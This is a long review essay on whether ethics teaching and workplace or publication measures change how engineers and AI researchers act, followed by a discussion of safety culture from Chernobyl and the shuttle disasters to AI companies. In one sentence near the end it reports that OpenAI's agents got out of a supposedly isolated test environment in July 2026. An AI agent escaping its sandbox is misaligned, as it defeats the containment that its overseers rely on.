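Some universities hope that students will learn responsibility by working with people outside the campus. Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes*, tested this in the Georgia Tech class that entered in 2017. They analyzed responses from 128 students who had answered both the first survey and another in the summer of 2019, halfway through the degree.

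Students who did more community work had somewhat higher social responsibility scores in 2019. An increase of one standard deviation in community work went with a score 0.26 standard deviations higher, or 0.14 after adjusting for attitudes at entry. Nearly half of the apparent benefit was therefore due to differences that existed before college, because students who already cared more tended to volunteer more.

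The remaining effect is small for the effort involved. One standard deviation on the researchers' index is 65 points, or roughly one weekly activity (50 points) plus one monthly activity (20 points). A student would have to take up both to raise her expected score by about 0.08 on a seven-point scale.

Even that may not be an effect of volunteering, because the researchers measured engagement over the same two years in which attitudes could change.

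The kind of activity seemed to matter. Students who did activities with friends or campus groups tended to have higher overall scores. Activities connected to a student's major or career were not significantly associated with higher overall scores, although they were associated with higher scores for professional development. Schiff and colleagues suggest that students keep their personal values separate from their professional lives. If so, a student might volunteer to build houses for poor families without connecting this with the software she writes.

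### Teaching students how to object

Many of the master's students Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed wouldn't have known what to do about an ethical problem at work. Modules that teach students to notice such problems don't prepare them to respond. Cech and Finelli have tried to provide that preparation at the University of Michigan by training engineers as "watchdogs" for public welfare.

Davis, Finelli and Cech (2022) began with two class sessions for electrical engineering master's students in 2021, described in *A graduate-level course module to introduce electrical engineering master’s students*. The students' accounts show why the researchers thought more training was needed. Ten of the 33 who answered a question about earlier training said they had received none in engineers' professional responsibilities. One who had received some said it felt "shoehorned in to check a box." Another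 student had heard coworkers discuss something unethical and told nobody, assuming it would get sorted out, but it became a huge problem for the company.

The researchers measured students' attitudes before and after the longer course that followed in fall 2024, which they had not done for those two sessions. The course met for two hours a week over seven weeks. According to Cech and Finelli, students first compared the IEEE code with the ethics statements of companies such as Google and Palantir. They then studied what stops engineers from acting, including depoliticization and technical/social dualism. Finally, they wrote opinion articles, learned about legal protections for whistleblowers, and planned how they would report several examples of wrongdoing.

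Sixteen students took the course, and the researchers surveyed them on the first and last days. The results differ for its three aims:

- **Recognizing responsibilities.** Students became significantly more likely to say that they worry about how advancing technology affects Americans' privacy and security. More of them also rejected the idea that engineering is less prone to corruption and cultural bias than other fields, but this change was not significant.
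- **Motivation.** Students agreed more strongly that it was important to them to have a career that helps people. With so few students, this is only a hint.
- **Known ways to intervene.** The evidence here comes from anonymous written reflections. One student wrote, "Now I know how to 'be' a whistleblower." Others said they knew their options or felt able to speak up.

Every student reported progress on at least one aim, but the questions invited this by presupposing that students had learned something. One asked how their understanding had changed, and another asked for the most important thing they had learned.

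Cech and Finelli also found that students came to agree more that their discipline "emphasizes the social responsibilities of engineers." Cech and Finelli take this as a sign that students had begun to see engineering as less separate from politics. A simpler explanation is that the students were reporting that their discipline had just given them a seven-week course on social responsibilities.

The course was an elective. Cech and Finelli suspect this makes their results conservative, because students who signed up probably cared about public welfare already and had less room to improve. That is reasonable for questions about how much students care. But people who choose a course are also more ready to learn from it, so a required course might achieve less.

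It is easier to test whether students know how to report a danger than whether they care about it. A teacher could ask which agency handles faulty medical devices, or what a company may legally do to an employee who contacts that agency, and mark the answers right or wrong. Because students can't fake this knowledge to please anyone, a course that teaches it could produce better evidence than most attitude surveys. It might also help engineers who stay silent because they think they have no power.

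### What students do afterward

The Toronto team has come closest to measuring what students do later. In a 2024 study, summarized in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, it asked whether students who had taken modules went on to learn more about ethics on their own, whether they were better at recognizing ethical issues during work placements, and whether the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The results suggest that modules can have these effects, though the team says more work is needed. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, the evaluation compares these students with others who took no modules, including during internships.

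This evidence is more informative than a survey on the last day of class because the students had been in real workplaces, but it still relies on self-reports. Nobody checked whether any of them had raised a problem with a manager, either by observing them or by asking the managers.

Better attitudes and reasoning don't guarantee better conduct. In the panel at 18 institutions, students' reasoning improved, but they became more likely to cheat. Howland and colleagues cite several studies that have linked dishonesty at college to dishonesty at work.

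Research on working scientists gives further reason for caution. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an attempt to discourage habits that fall short of fraud but make findings less reliable. The intervention didn't have the intended effect, and if anything it seemed to encourage people to rationalize such habits. The paper notes that research ethics training has produced marginal benefits in some studies, little or none in others, and unwanted effects in a few. In some settings, trainees became overconfident about how well they could handle problems and how ethical they were.

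Overconfidence is a particular concern for embedded ethics because both the Toronto and Northeastern evaluations count greater confidence as a success. A programmer who feels sure she can spot ethical problems may be less inclined to ask someone outside her team to check. At Northeastern, agreement that designers need experts from other disciplines rose by only 0.07 points, slightly less than the rise on the question about students' past choice of major.

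### Which teaching has the best support

None of the five main studies assigned students at random, and none measured conduct independently of students' own reports. They differ in how well they handle other problems.

| Study | Comparison group | Loss of students or responses | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horton's team, Toronto, 2022 | Students in another version of the course | Larger loss possible than the 842 participants suggest | End of the study |
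| Kopec and colleagues | None | 189 usable pairs from 416 enrolled students | Within two weeks of the last session |
| Cech and Finelli | None | None reported among 16 students | Last day of class |
| Schiff and colleagues | Students who did less community work | 128 of the 845 who answered the first survey | After two years of college |
| Frye and Streiner | Students without that kind of teaching | 1,675 usable surveys of 3,678 | One survey only |

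The evidence is strongest for ethics modules inside technical courses. They produced a sizable gain over a comparison group at Toronto and smaller changes at Northeastern, and no other kind of teaching was associated with higher ratings on all three of Cech's questions. Cech and Finelli describe their own stand-alone course as second best. They cite earlier research in which ethics taught inside engineering courses influenced students more, and they worry that a separate course reinforces the division between technical and social work. Their survey of working engineers supports the same conclusion, though it relies on memory, with the problems described earlier.

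The evidence for ethics modules is moderate for students' interest and confidence at the end of a term, weak for any later effects, and weaker still for conduct. None of the studies directly compared modules with a separate course on the same material, so it is also uncertain whether modules work better than good separate courses.

Modules take little enough staff time to justify trying them on this evidence. At Northeastern, two permanent teachers ran them in seven class sections, using a share of their time equal to one course a semester. They had no help from philosophy doctoral students and often little involvement from the computing instructors, though Harvard's well-known program had treated both as important. A 2023 study by the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative suggests that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes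 and confidence.

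## What workplace and publication measures have changed

Employers, conferences and funders have tried several ways to get people who already build technology to consider its social consequences. The most rigorous test, a randomized experiment with the ACM code of ethics, found no effect. Some research projects changed after reviewers raised ethical objections to a paper or funders delayed a grant for an ethics review. Most of the other evidence is self-reported, including the evidence on employer training, which appeared to make little difference in Cech and Finelli's survey of US engineers.

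### Showing developers the ACM code

Professional societies intend their codes of ethics to guide members' decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of the ACM's code on 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

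Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, telling one that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards and the other that it rested on the ACM code. They showed the second group a short version of the code and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes about matters such as users' data, intellectual property and honesty with customers. Most were based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

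The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper does not report its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. A rough standard calculation suggests that, with 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 76% in the share choosing a particular action. Among the students, the share would have had to rise to about 82%. Correcting for 11 tests made the study even less sensitive. In the vignette on users' data, for example, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 44% of the others, and the study was too small to tell whether this difference was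 due to chance. Adding up each person's ethical choices across all the vignettes would have given a more sensitive test, but the researchers analyzed each vignette separately.

Another limitation is that the control group had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. Participants also reported what they would do at an imaginary company, where refusing an order had no consequences for them. McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several studies of simulated decisions found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect.

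One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that cut emissions only when it detected an official test. About 43% of the professionals who had seen the code said they would write test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not. (The published results label the two answers only A and B. But 47 of the 63 students chose B, which is too many for B to be the cheating option, because none of the 19 students who recognized the scandal chose to cheat.)

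Of the 44 students who did not mention the Volkswagen scandal, 12 would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is worth testing, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who knew about it may already have cared more about such issues, or may have remembered that the company got caught.

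### Impact statements and checklists

An impact statement is a passage in a paper or proposal where researchers describe the possible social effects of their work. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include one that covered both good and bad effects.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analyzed a sample of 300 statements. They identified themes in which consequences the statements discussed (including bias, privacy, labor and the environment), how specific and certain the statements were about them, and what they recommended for reducing harm. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, compiled and analyzed all 1,898 statements from that year. Summarizing their results, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*,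 write that researchers struggled with the requirement and that the quality of their reflections was "spotty at best."

The rule did change what papers contained, since almost none of the earlier papers in Birhane's sample had mentioned possible harm. But an analysis of the statements can't show whether writing them changed the research, and most authors would have finished the work before writing one.

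NeurIPS relaxed the requirement after a year and moved the question into a longer checklist on responsible research. The current NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) makes the checklist mandatory but does not require a broader impacts section. Authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts toward the page limit, which leaves less space for results.

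NeurIPS will reject papers without a checklist before review, according to the instructions reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026). Authors answer each question with "yes," "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, honestly answers "no" to the question on social impact, as the rules allow, and explains that it mentions one benefit, less fishing for significant results, but does not address any negative effects.

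NeurIPS is lenient because it wants authors to be open about possible harms. It tells reviewers to reward openness, and authors would have less reason to be open if a candid answer could get their paper rejected. But the rule also lets authors who haven't thought about harm pass by saying so. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field seldom write ethics statements and often write them badly. It argues that a long checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one but expects a discussion of social impacts in the paper itself.

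NeurIPS reviewers can also flag a paper for possible violations of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs can reject it in extreme cases.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examined whether such flags change the research. It used submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, because ICLR publishes reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of these and compared the parts reviewers had objected to with the original submissions.

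| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers with real changes are some of the best evidence that any measure affects conduct, because the researchers compared the work itself instead of relying on authors' accounts. Some authors had added safety evaluations, and others had obtained consent, removed identifying details or restricted access to their data.

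Still, 17% could be too high or too low an estimate of the flags' effect. Some authors may have made the changes for unrelated reasons, and the study had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. On the other hand, the team could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it found no later version of 1,411 papers. Some flags also may not have warranted a change. In the 25 review histories the team read closely, usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

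Those histories also suggest why so few changes last. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version. Once a conference rejects a paper, its reviewers can no longer influence it, and the next conference's reviewers may never learn of their objections. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

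Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process," and another said they had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged. Three people can't represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

### Holding back a grant until the review ends

By the time a conference reviews a paper, researchers have collected their data and run most of their experiments. Stanford University therefore set up a review at the start of projects, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe and evaluate. The Ethics and Society Review covers the harm to society that ordinary research ethics boards leave out. It works as follows:

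1. Researchers who apply for a grant attach a statement, often about a page long, on the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. They also explain how the project's design will reduce those risks.
2. The funding program judges the proposals on their merits as usual, then sends the ones it wants to fund to the ethics panel.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
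4. The panel clears some projects immediately. It asks the other teams to respond to its comments, and the two sides look for ways to reduce the risks. The panel can recommend against funding, but only as a last resort.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding program, which makes the final decision. The program releases no money until this process is complete.

The requirement to describe countermeasures came from experience. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

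In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Some commitments were much stronger than others. A team building AI tutors responded to a concern about replacing teachers by promising to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. It also promised to test them with diverse groups of students. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work promised to explain the privacy features in its papers, but this would not stop an employer from using the technology for surveillance.

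Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and got answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without a response would do so only if required.

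In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name something specific they had changed, and two of these changes were significant. One engineering team was rethinking its main research question to put privacy first. Six other researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to influence later decisions. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference if they had not concerned data the team had already collected.

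The four specific changes are better evidence than the 58%, because a researcher might say that a review "influenced" a design after only thinking harder about it. But these are researchers' own reports to the university that ran the review, and the evaluation doesn't show what they would have done without it. Some had chosen this grant program because of the review. Stanford planned to revisit the commitments in annual grant reports, but the evaluation came too early to show whether researchers had kept them.

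Part of the effect may come from knowing that somebody will read the statement. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology because the team didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) and the people who run the review told the National Science Foundation in a letter that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in funding by November 2024. The letter describes a team that planned a tool to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Examples in the statement's instructions made the team realize that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards, and the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists. They found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help, so the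 panel developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI and the review's organizers chose a successful case, but it shows that a compulsory review can lead people to do more than it requires.

### Working alongside research teams

Another approach, socio-technical integration research, places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory for weeks or months to discuss the researchers' decisions with them regularly. Erik Fisher developed this approach with others. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of this method, including one by Schuurbiers in 2011, have documented "modulations," or changes in what researchers consider or do as a result of these conversations.

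Suppose a scholar asks why a team is training a skin-cancer model on photographs from only one hospital, and the team then adds photographs from a second hospital with more dark-skinned patients. Anyone could verify that change by looking at the data, so recording such changes can produce better evidence than a questionnaire. But if the scholar who asked the question also reports the change, they may overestimate their influence, because the team might have added the second hospital anyway.

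Google has used shorter sessions. Lange and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company, ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for its engineering teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The workshops address disengagement directly by trying to change the view that ethical questions fall outside an engineer's job. The team's 2023 paper, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describes an earlier, four-step version.

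A workshop now takes one or two days and has three phases. Facilitators first present a story set in the future about the team's own technology, and participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to abuse it. The team then discusses which values are at stake and what it is responsible for. Finally, it writes specific objectives, such as an investigation or a design change, into its ordinary planning documents. It may also drop a goal.

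Lange and colleagues identify 24 ways such workshops go wrong. Engineers may see no connection with their work, for example, or dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand the technology. Junior staff may keep quiet while senior colleagues reach an easy consensus. These problems arose even though every team had volunteered, so they would probably be worse among engineers who had to attend.

The paper is useful for planning a workshop, but it doesn't show that the workshops changed any products. The facilitators sometimes checked whether teams had met their objectives, but not systematically. Google could measure the effect with fairly little work by counting how many objectives each team met, since the teams' plans already list them.

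### An impact assessment for industry researchers

Deng and colleagues designed a tool that researchers in companies could use on their own. They first interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. Many believed that their work affected society only through products, but they often didn't know whether or how product teams would use it. Some left the consequences to those teams. The researchers also worked in companies that valued speed, and they confused harm to society with risks to study participants.

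The team worked with these researchers and 16 experts to develop a form with 16 questions. The questions cover who might use the research or be affected by it, what harm could come from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, and how to reduce the most serious risks.

Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company then tried the form on their current projects for a week, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider possible harm. One had assumed an aid for blind people could have no bad effects, but discovered some while filling in the form and planned to change the design.

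All 15 would recommend the form to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. Many found it too long. One intern said they would complete it if given a proper incentive, such as a meeting to discuss the answers, but perhaps not voluntarily on other projects.

The study had no control group, and nobody checked whether the intern who planned a new design carried it out. Interns may also have more time than permanent staff. The team had hoped to recruit full-time researchers, but the researchers were reluctant to give up the time or to reveal unpublished ideas.

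### Ethics work at personal risk

Measures like these need advocates, and advocating for them inside a company can be risky. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs," people who try to put AI ethics into practice at technology companies. They found that companies often leave this work to individual initiative instead of building it into their procedures. Because companies promote people according to measurable results, time spent on ethics can count against an employee.

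The interviewees' caution supports this account. Even those who agreed to take part were worried about being recorded, quoted or identified, especially if they still worked in the field. One had started his previous company's AI ethics initiatives and left after realizing that "there were really no protections in place for me."

Interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. But people who felt most at risk may have refused to take part. Deng and colleagues also note that researchers who draw attention to harm face a more immediate danger to their jobs in companies than in academia. If an ethics specialist can only persuade, a manager with a deadline can ignore the advice without consequence, while the specialist suffers for having given it. At Stanford, by contrast, the panel's first comments are anonymous, and a researcher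 who ignores them risks losing the grant.

### How the measures compare

The measures differ in when they take place, what depends on them, who bears the cost and whether anyone measured conduct.

| Measure | Timing | What depends on it | Who bears the cost | Was conduct measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | At an imagined decision | Nothing | Participants | No, only intentions |
| NeurIPS checklist | When submitting a paper | Getting a review, but rarely the answers given | Authors | No, only what they wrote |
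| Ethics flags at ICLR | After submission | Possibly reviewers' scores, until the decision | Authors, who may have to redo work | Yes, by comparing versions of papers |
| Stanford's review | Before funding | The grant | Applicants and the faculty panel | No, only researchers' reports |
| Scholars in laboratories | During the research | Nothing formal | The scholar and the laboratory | Partly, through documented changes |
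| Google's workshops | During a project | Nothing formal | Google and teams that volunteer | Not systematically |
| Impact assessment form | At any stage | Nothing | The individual researcher | No, only users' opinions |

The Stanford interviews and the flagged papers don't show that early review works better than late review. A quarter of the researchers interviewed at Stanford named a specific change, and only 17% of the flagged papers had one, but with 16 interviews, the true share at Stanford could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The figures are also hard to compare because the researchers described their own projects, while outsiders judged the papers. One Stanford researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice because the data already existed, which is better evidence that timing matters.

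Somewhat more evidence suggests that personal consequences matter. Researchers submitting to ICLR conceded points while their scores depended on it, then dropped the concessions later. The examples of the intern who wanted an incentive and the engineer who feared embarrassment also support this. Laboratory integration is a partial exception, because scholars have documented changes in laboratories where they had no formal power, although regular conversations with someone nearby may themselves create an obligation.

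Compulsory measures also reach disengaged engineers, who are unlikely to volunteer for a two-day ethics workshop but will fill in a form to get a grant. The NeurIPS checklist is compulsory too, but authors can satisfy it by admitting that they haven't considered any harm. Stanford's applicants can't rely on that answer, because someone reads it and can ask for a better one before they receive the money.

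## What the evidence implies for safety culture in AI companies

Studies of engineers' attitudes are only weak evidence that AI companies will have a poor safety culture. Some of the best-documented failures of safety culture happened in organizations whose engineers cared a great deal about safety but lacked the authority to stop a launch. Recent events at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that authority and outside pressure matter at least as much as what staff believe.

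### From Chernobyl to a general idea

The term "safety culture" came into use after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it later that year in a report on the accident and defined it in 1991. Under their definition, an organization has a safety culture if giving safety issues the attention their significance warrants is an overriding priority. The definition covers how organizations work as well as what individuals think, so a company can't satisfy it just by hiring conscientious people.

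The experts' 1986 report mainly blamed the plant's operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems during a test. In 1992, they gave more weight to the reactor's design. Operators insert control rods to shut a reactor down, but in this type of reactor the rods could briefly increase the power instead. Engineers had seen this happen at another Soviet plant in 1983, and the designers never made the changes they had promised. The experts now found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as in the control room.

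### How engineers came to accept a known fault

Three months before Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through the joint.

Many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the cause was the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept something that its own standards once counted as a fault. At NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, she found the same sequence repeated over several years:

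1. Engineers see a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk may be higher than they thought.
3. They review the evidence. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with more erosion than the flight had caused, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They officially accept the risk, so erosion within the tested limit no longer counts as a reason to stop.
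5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which makes the next case of erosion easier to accept.

A safety standard can slip without anyone ceasing to care. Each of NASA's decisions about the shuttle's O-rings followed its procedures and relied on real tests, and each lowered the standard only a little. The shuttle kept flying even though, by April 1985, gas had burned right through the first O-ring in one joint and damaged the second.

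Vaughan also explained why nobody stopped this. Pressure to fly on schedule made delay hard to justify without firm proof of danger. Information about the joint was spread across many offices and reports, and senior managers saw shortened versions that made the problem look routine. She called this structural secrecy because it arose from how the organization divided its work, without anyone having to hide anything.

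On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did object. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failure of the joint could kill people. He argued against the launch that night, but he couldn't quantify the effect of cold, and NASA habitually gave little weight to dangers that hadn't been quantified.

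Boisjoly would presumably have scored well on any survey of concern for public welfare. His concern didn't protect the crew because other people made the final decision and expected him to prove that the launch was unsafe.

In February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. NASA required that no debris hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. As with Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The board recommended an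 independent technical authority to control any departure from the safety requirements.

Both investigations began after a disaster, which limits how much they can prove. Engineers routinely accept small deviations, and most never lead to an accident. To learn how dangerous the habit is, a researcher would also have to examine projects where engineers accepted deviations and no accident followed. But the two accidents show that an organization can have a poor safety culture even if its engineers are not disengaged.

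### Four premises, tested one at a time

The argument from studies of engineers to AI safety has four premises:

1. Engineering education or work makes people care less about public welfare.
2. The same thing happens to people who develop AI.
3. People who care less behave differently at work, for example by looking for fewer hazards or reporting fewer.
4. Those differences in behavior make the company's AI systems less safe.

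The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Even if each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true would be about 24%.

The panel studies conflict on whether education lowers students' concern about social consequences, and even the decline in Cech's panel was modest. Education may lower concern in some programs, but it would be rash to assume that it did so for any particular company's recruits.

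There is even less evidence that AI developers become disengaged. No panel study has followed them, and the computing majors at Georgia Tech may already have been less concerned than other students when they arrived. Companies that present safety as part of their mission may instead attract people who worry about AI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI has several thousand employees, so the signatures don't show what most of them think, but they are hard to reconcile with general indifference.

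The best evidence on how much concern affects conduct comes from outside engineering. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, combined 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behavior by only 0.36. If concern for the public affected conduct at the same rate, the drop in Cech's panel (0.26) would change conduct by about 0.14 standard deviations. The true effect is probably smaller, because general attitudes are less closely tied to behavior than intentions are. Developers who care also often lack the power to act.

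The effect of better individual conduct on a company's safety depends on how the company responds. Boisjoly reported the hazard and argued against the launch, but the shuttle flew anyway. Larger studies of workplace accidents also leave it unclear how much individuals can improve safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined earlier research on safety climate, which is how much priority employees think their organization gives to safety. They found that injuries predicted safety climate better than the reverse. Part of the link between attitudes and accidents therefore seems to come from accidents changing what employees think of their employer.

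The argument is weak as a whole, mainly because so little is known about AI developers and because how people act depends on much besides how concerned they are. Surveys of students are a poor way to find out whether AI companies have good safety cultures, but the weakness of the argument doesn't show that they do.

### Incentives, competition and authority

On a rival view, attitudes matter little because the situation determines what companies do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of teams racing to develop a powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, more teams or more hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster, particularly when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's progress.

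Competition could make concern irrelevant, as a hypothetical example shows. Two companies must each decide whether to spend six extra weeks testing a model. Each values preventing the harm that its test would avert at 10 points, but would lose 15 points by releasing its model after its rival. Neither tests, and neither would if ethics training raised the 10 points to 14. A rule that delayed both releases would remove the penalty for releasing second, and the original 10 points would then be reason enough to test.

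Training would change the outcome only if it raised the value above 15. So the rival view implies that attitudes matter, but only when a decision is close. It also predicts that changing incentives should affect conduct even if nobody's attitudes change. The interviews with developers fit this prediction, since companies welcomed concerns about crane accidents and dismissed those that threatened revenue.

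Staff can sometimes change the incentives, though. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought him back, and he returned within days. The dispute showed that AI companies depend on people who are hard to replace, although it was not a simple contest between safety and speed. If a large share of these employees refused to work on an untested model, the company would have a strong reason to test it.

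### When safety itself becomes a technical specialty

Another criticism is that AI companies may care about safety but define it too narrowly. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that technical work on controlling AI models can't make them safe, because the harm the models do also depends on the people and institutions that use them. They add that technologists should not decide alone which risks count or whose values an AI system should follow.

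A company might employ hundreds of people to test whether its models deceive users, but leave their effects on workers or the police to a small policy department with no say over releases. This would repeat the technical/social dualism inside the safety team. Its researchers could be deeply committed to safety and still treat most social consequences as someone else's job.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating AI safety with preventing human extinction, because this may drive away researchers who care about other dangers and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures altogether. Their literature review found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems. But the examples they emphasize, such as making models robust to malicious inputs and working out how models reach their answers, are technical.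 Their findings therefore support a broader idea of safety more clearly than they support the charge of dualism.

Technical work is also necessary to prevent some failures. Wider public consultation wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) from getting out of a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. But people outside a lab can often name hazards that its staff overlook, as the students who visited the facial-expression lab did.

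### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Company cases are more useful if we separate noticing a danger, reporting it to people who need to know, and acting on it, because a company can do one of these well and another badly.

In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. By Leike's account, which is one side of a dispute over resources, staff had noticed problems and raised them, but the company failed to act, giving their work too little priority and computing power.

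The departures also exposed a problem with how employees can raise concerns. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned this practice after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of AI's risks don't involve breaking any law.

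More warnings followed in 2026. In February, several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). In July, senior staff from the largest AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026).

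These people had noticed a danger and reported it. Vice presidents asked the government to act, which suggests they thought their own companies couldn't slow down alone. This fits the view that competition matters more than attitudes. Their approach is also compatible with Florman's argument, because they told public officials about their concerns and let the officials decide.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October and called the company's culture "broken." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

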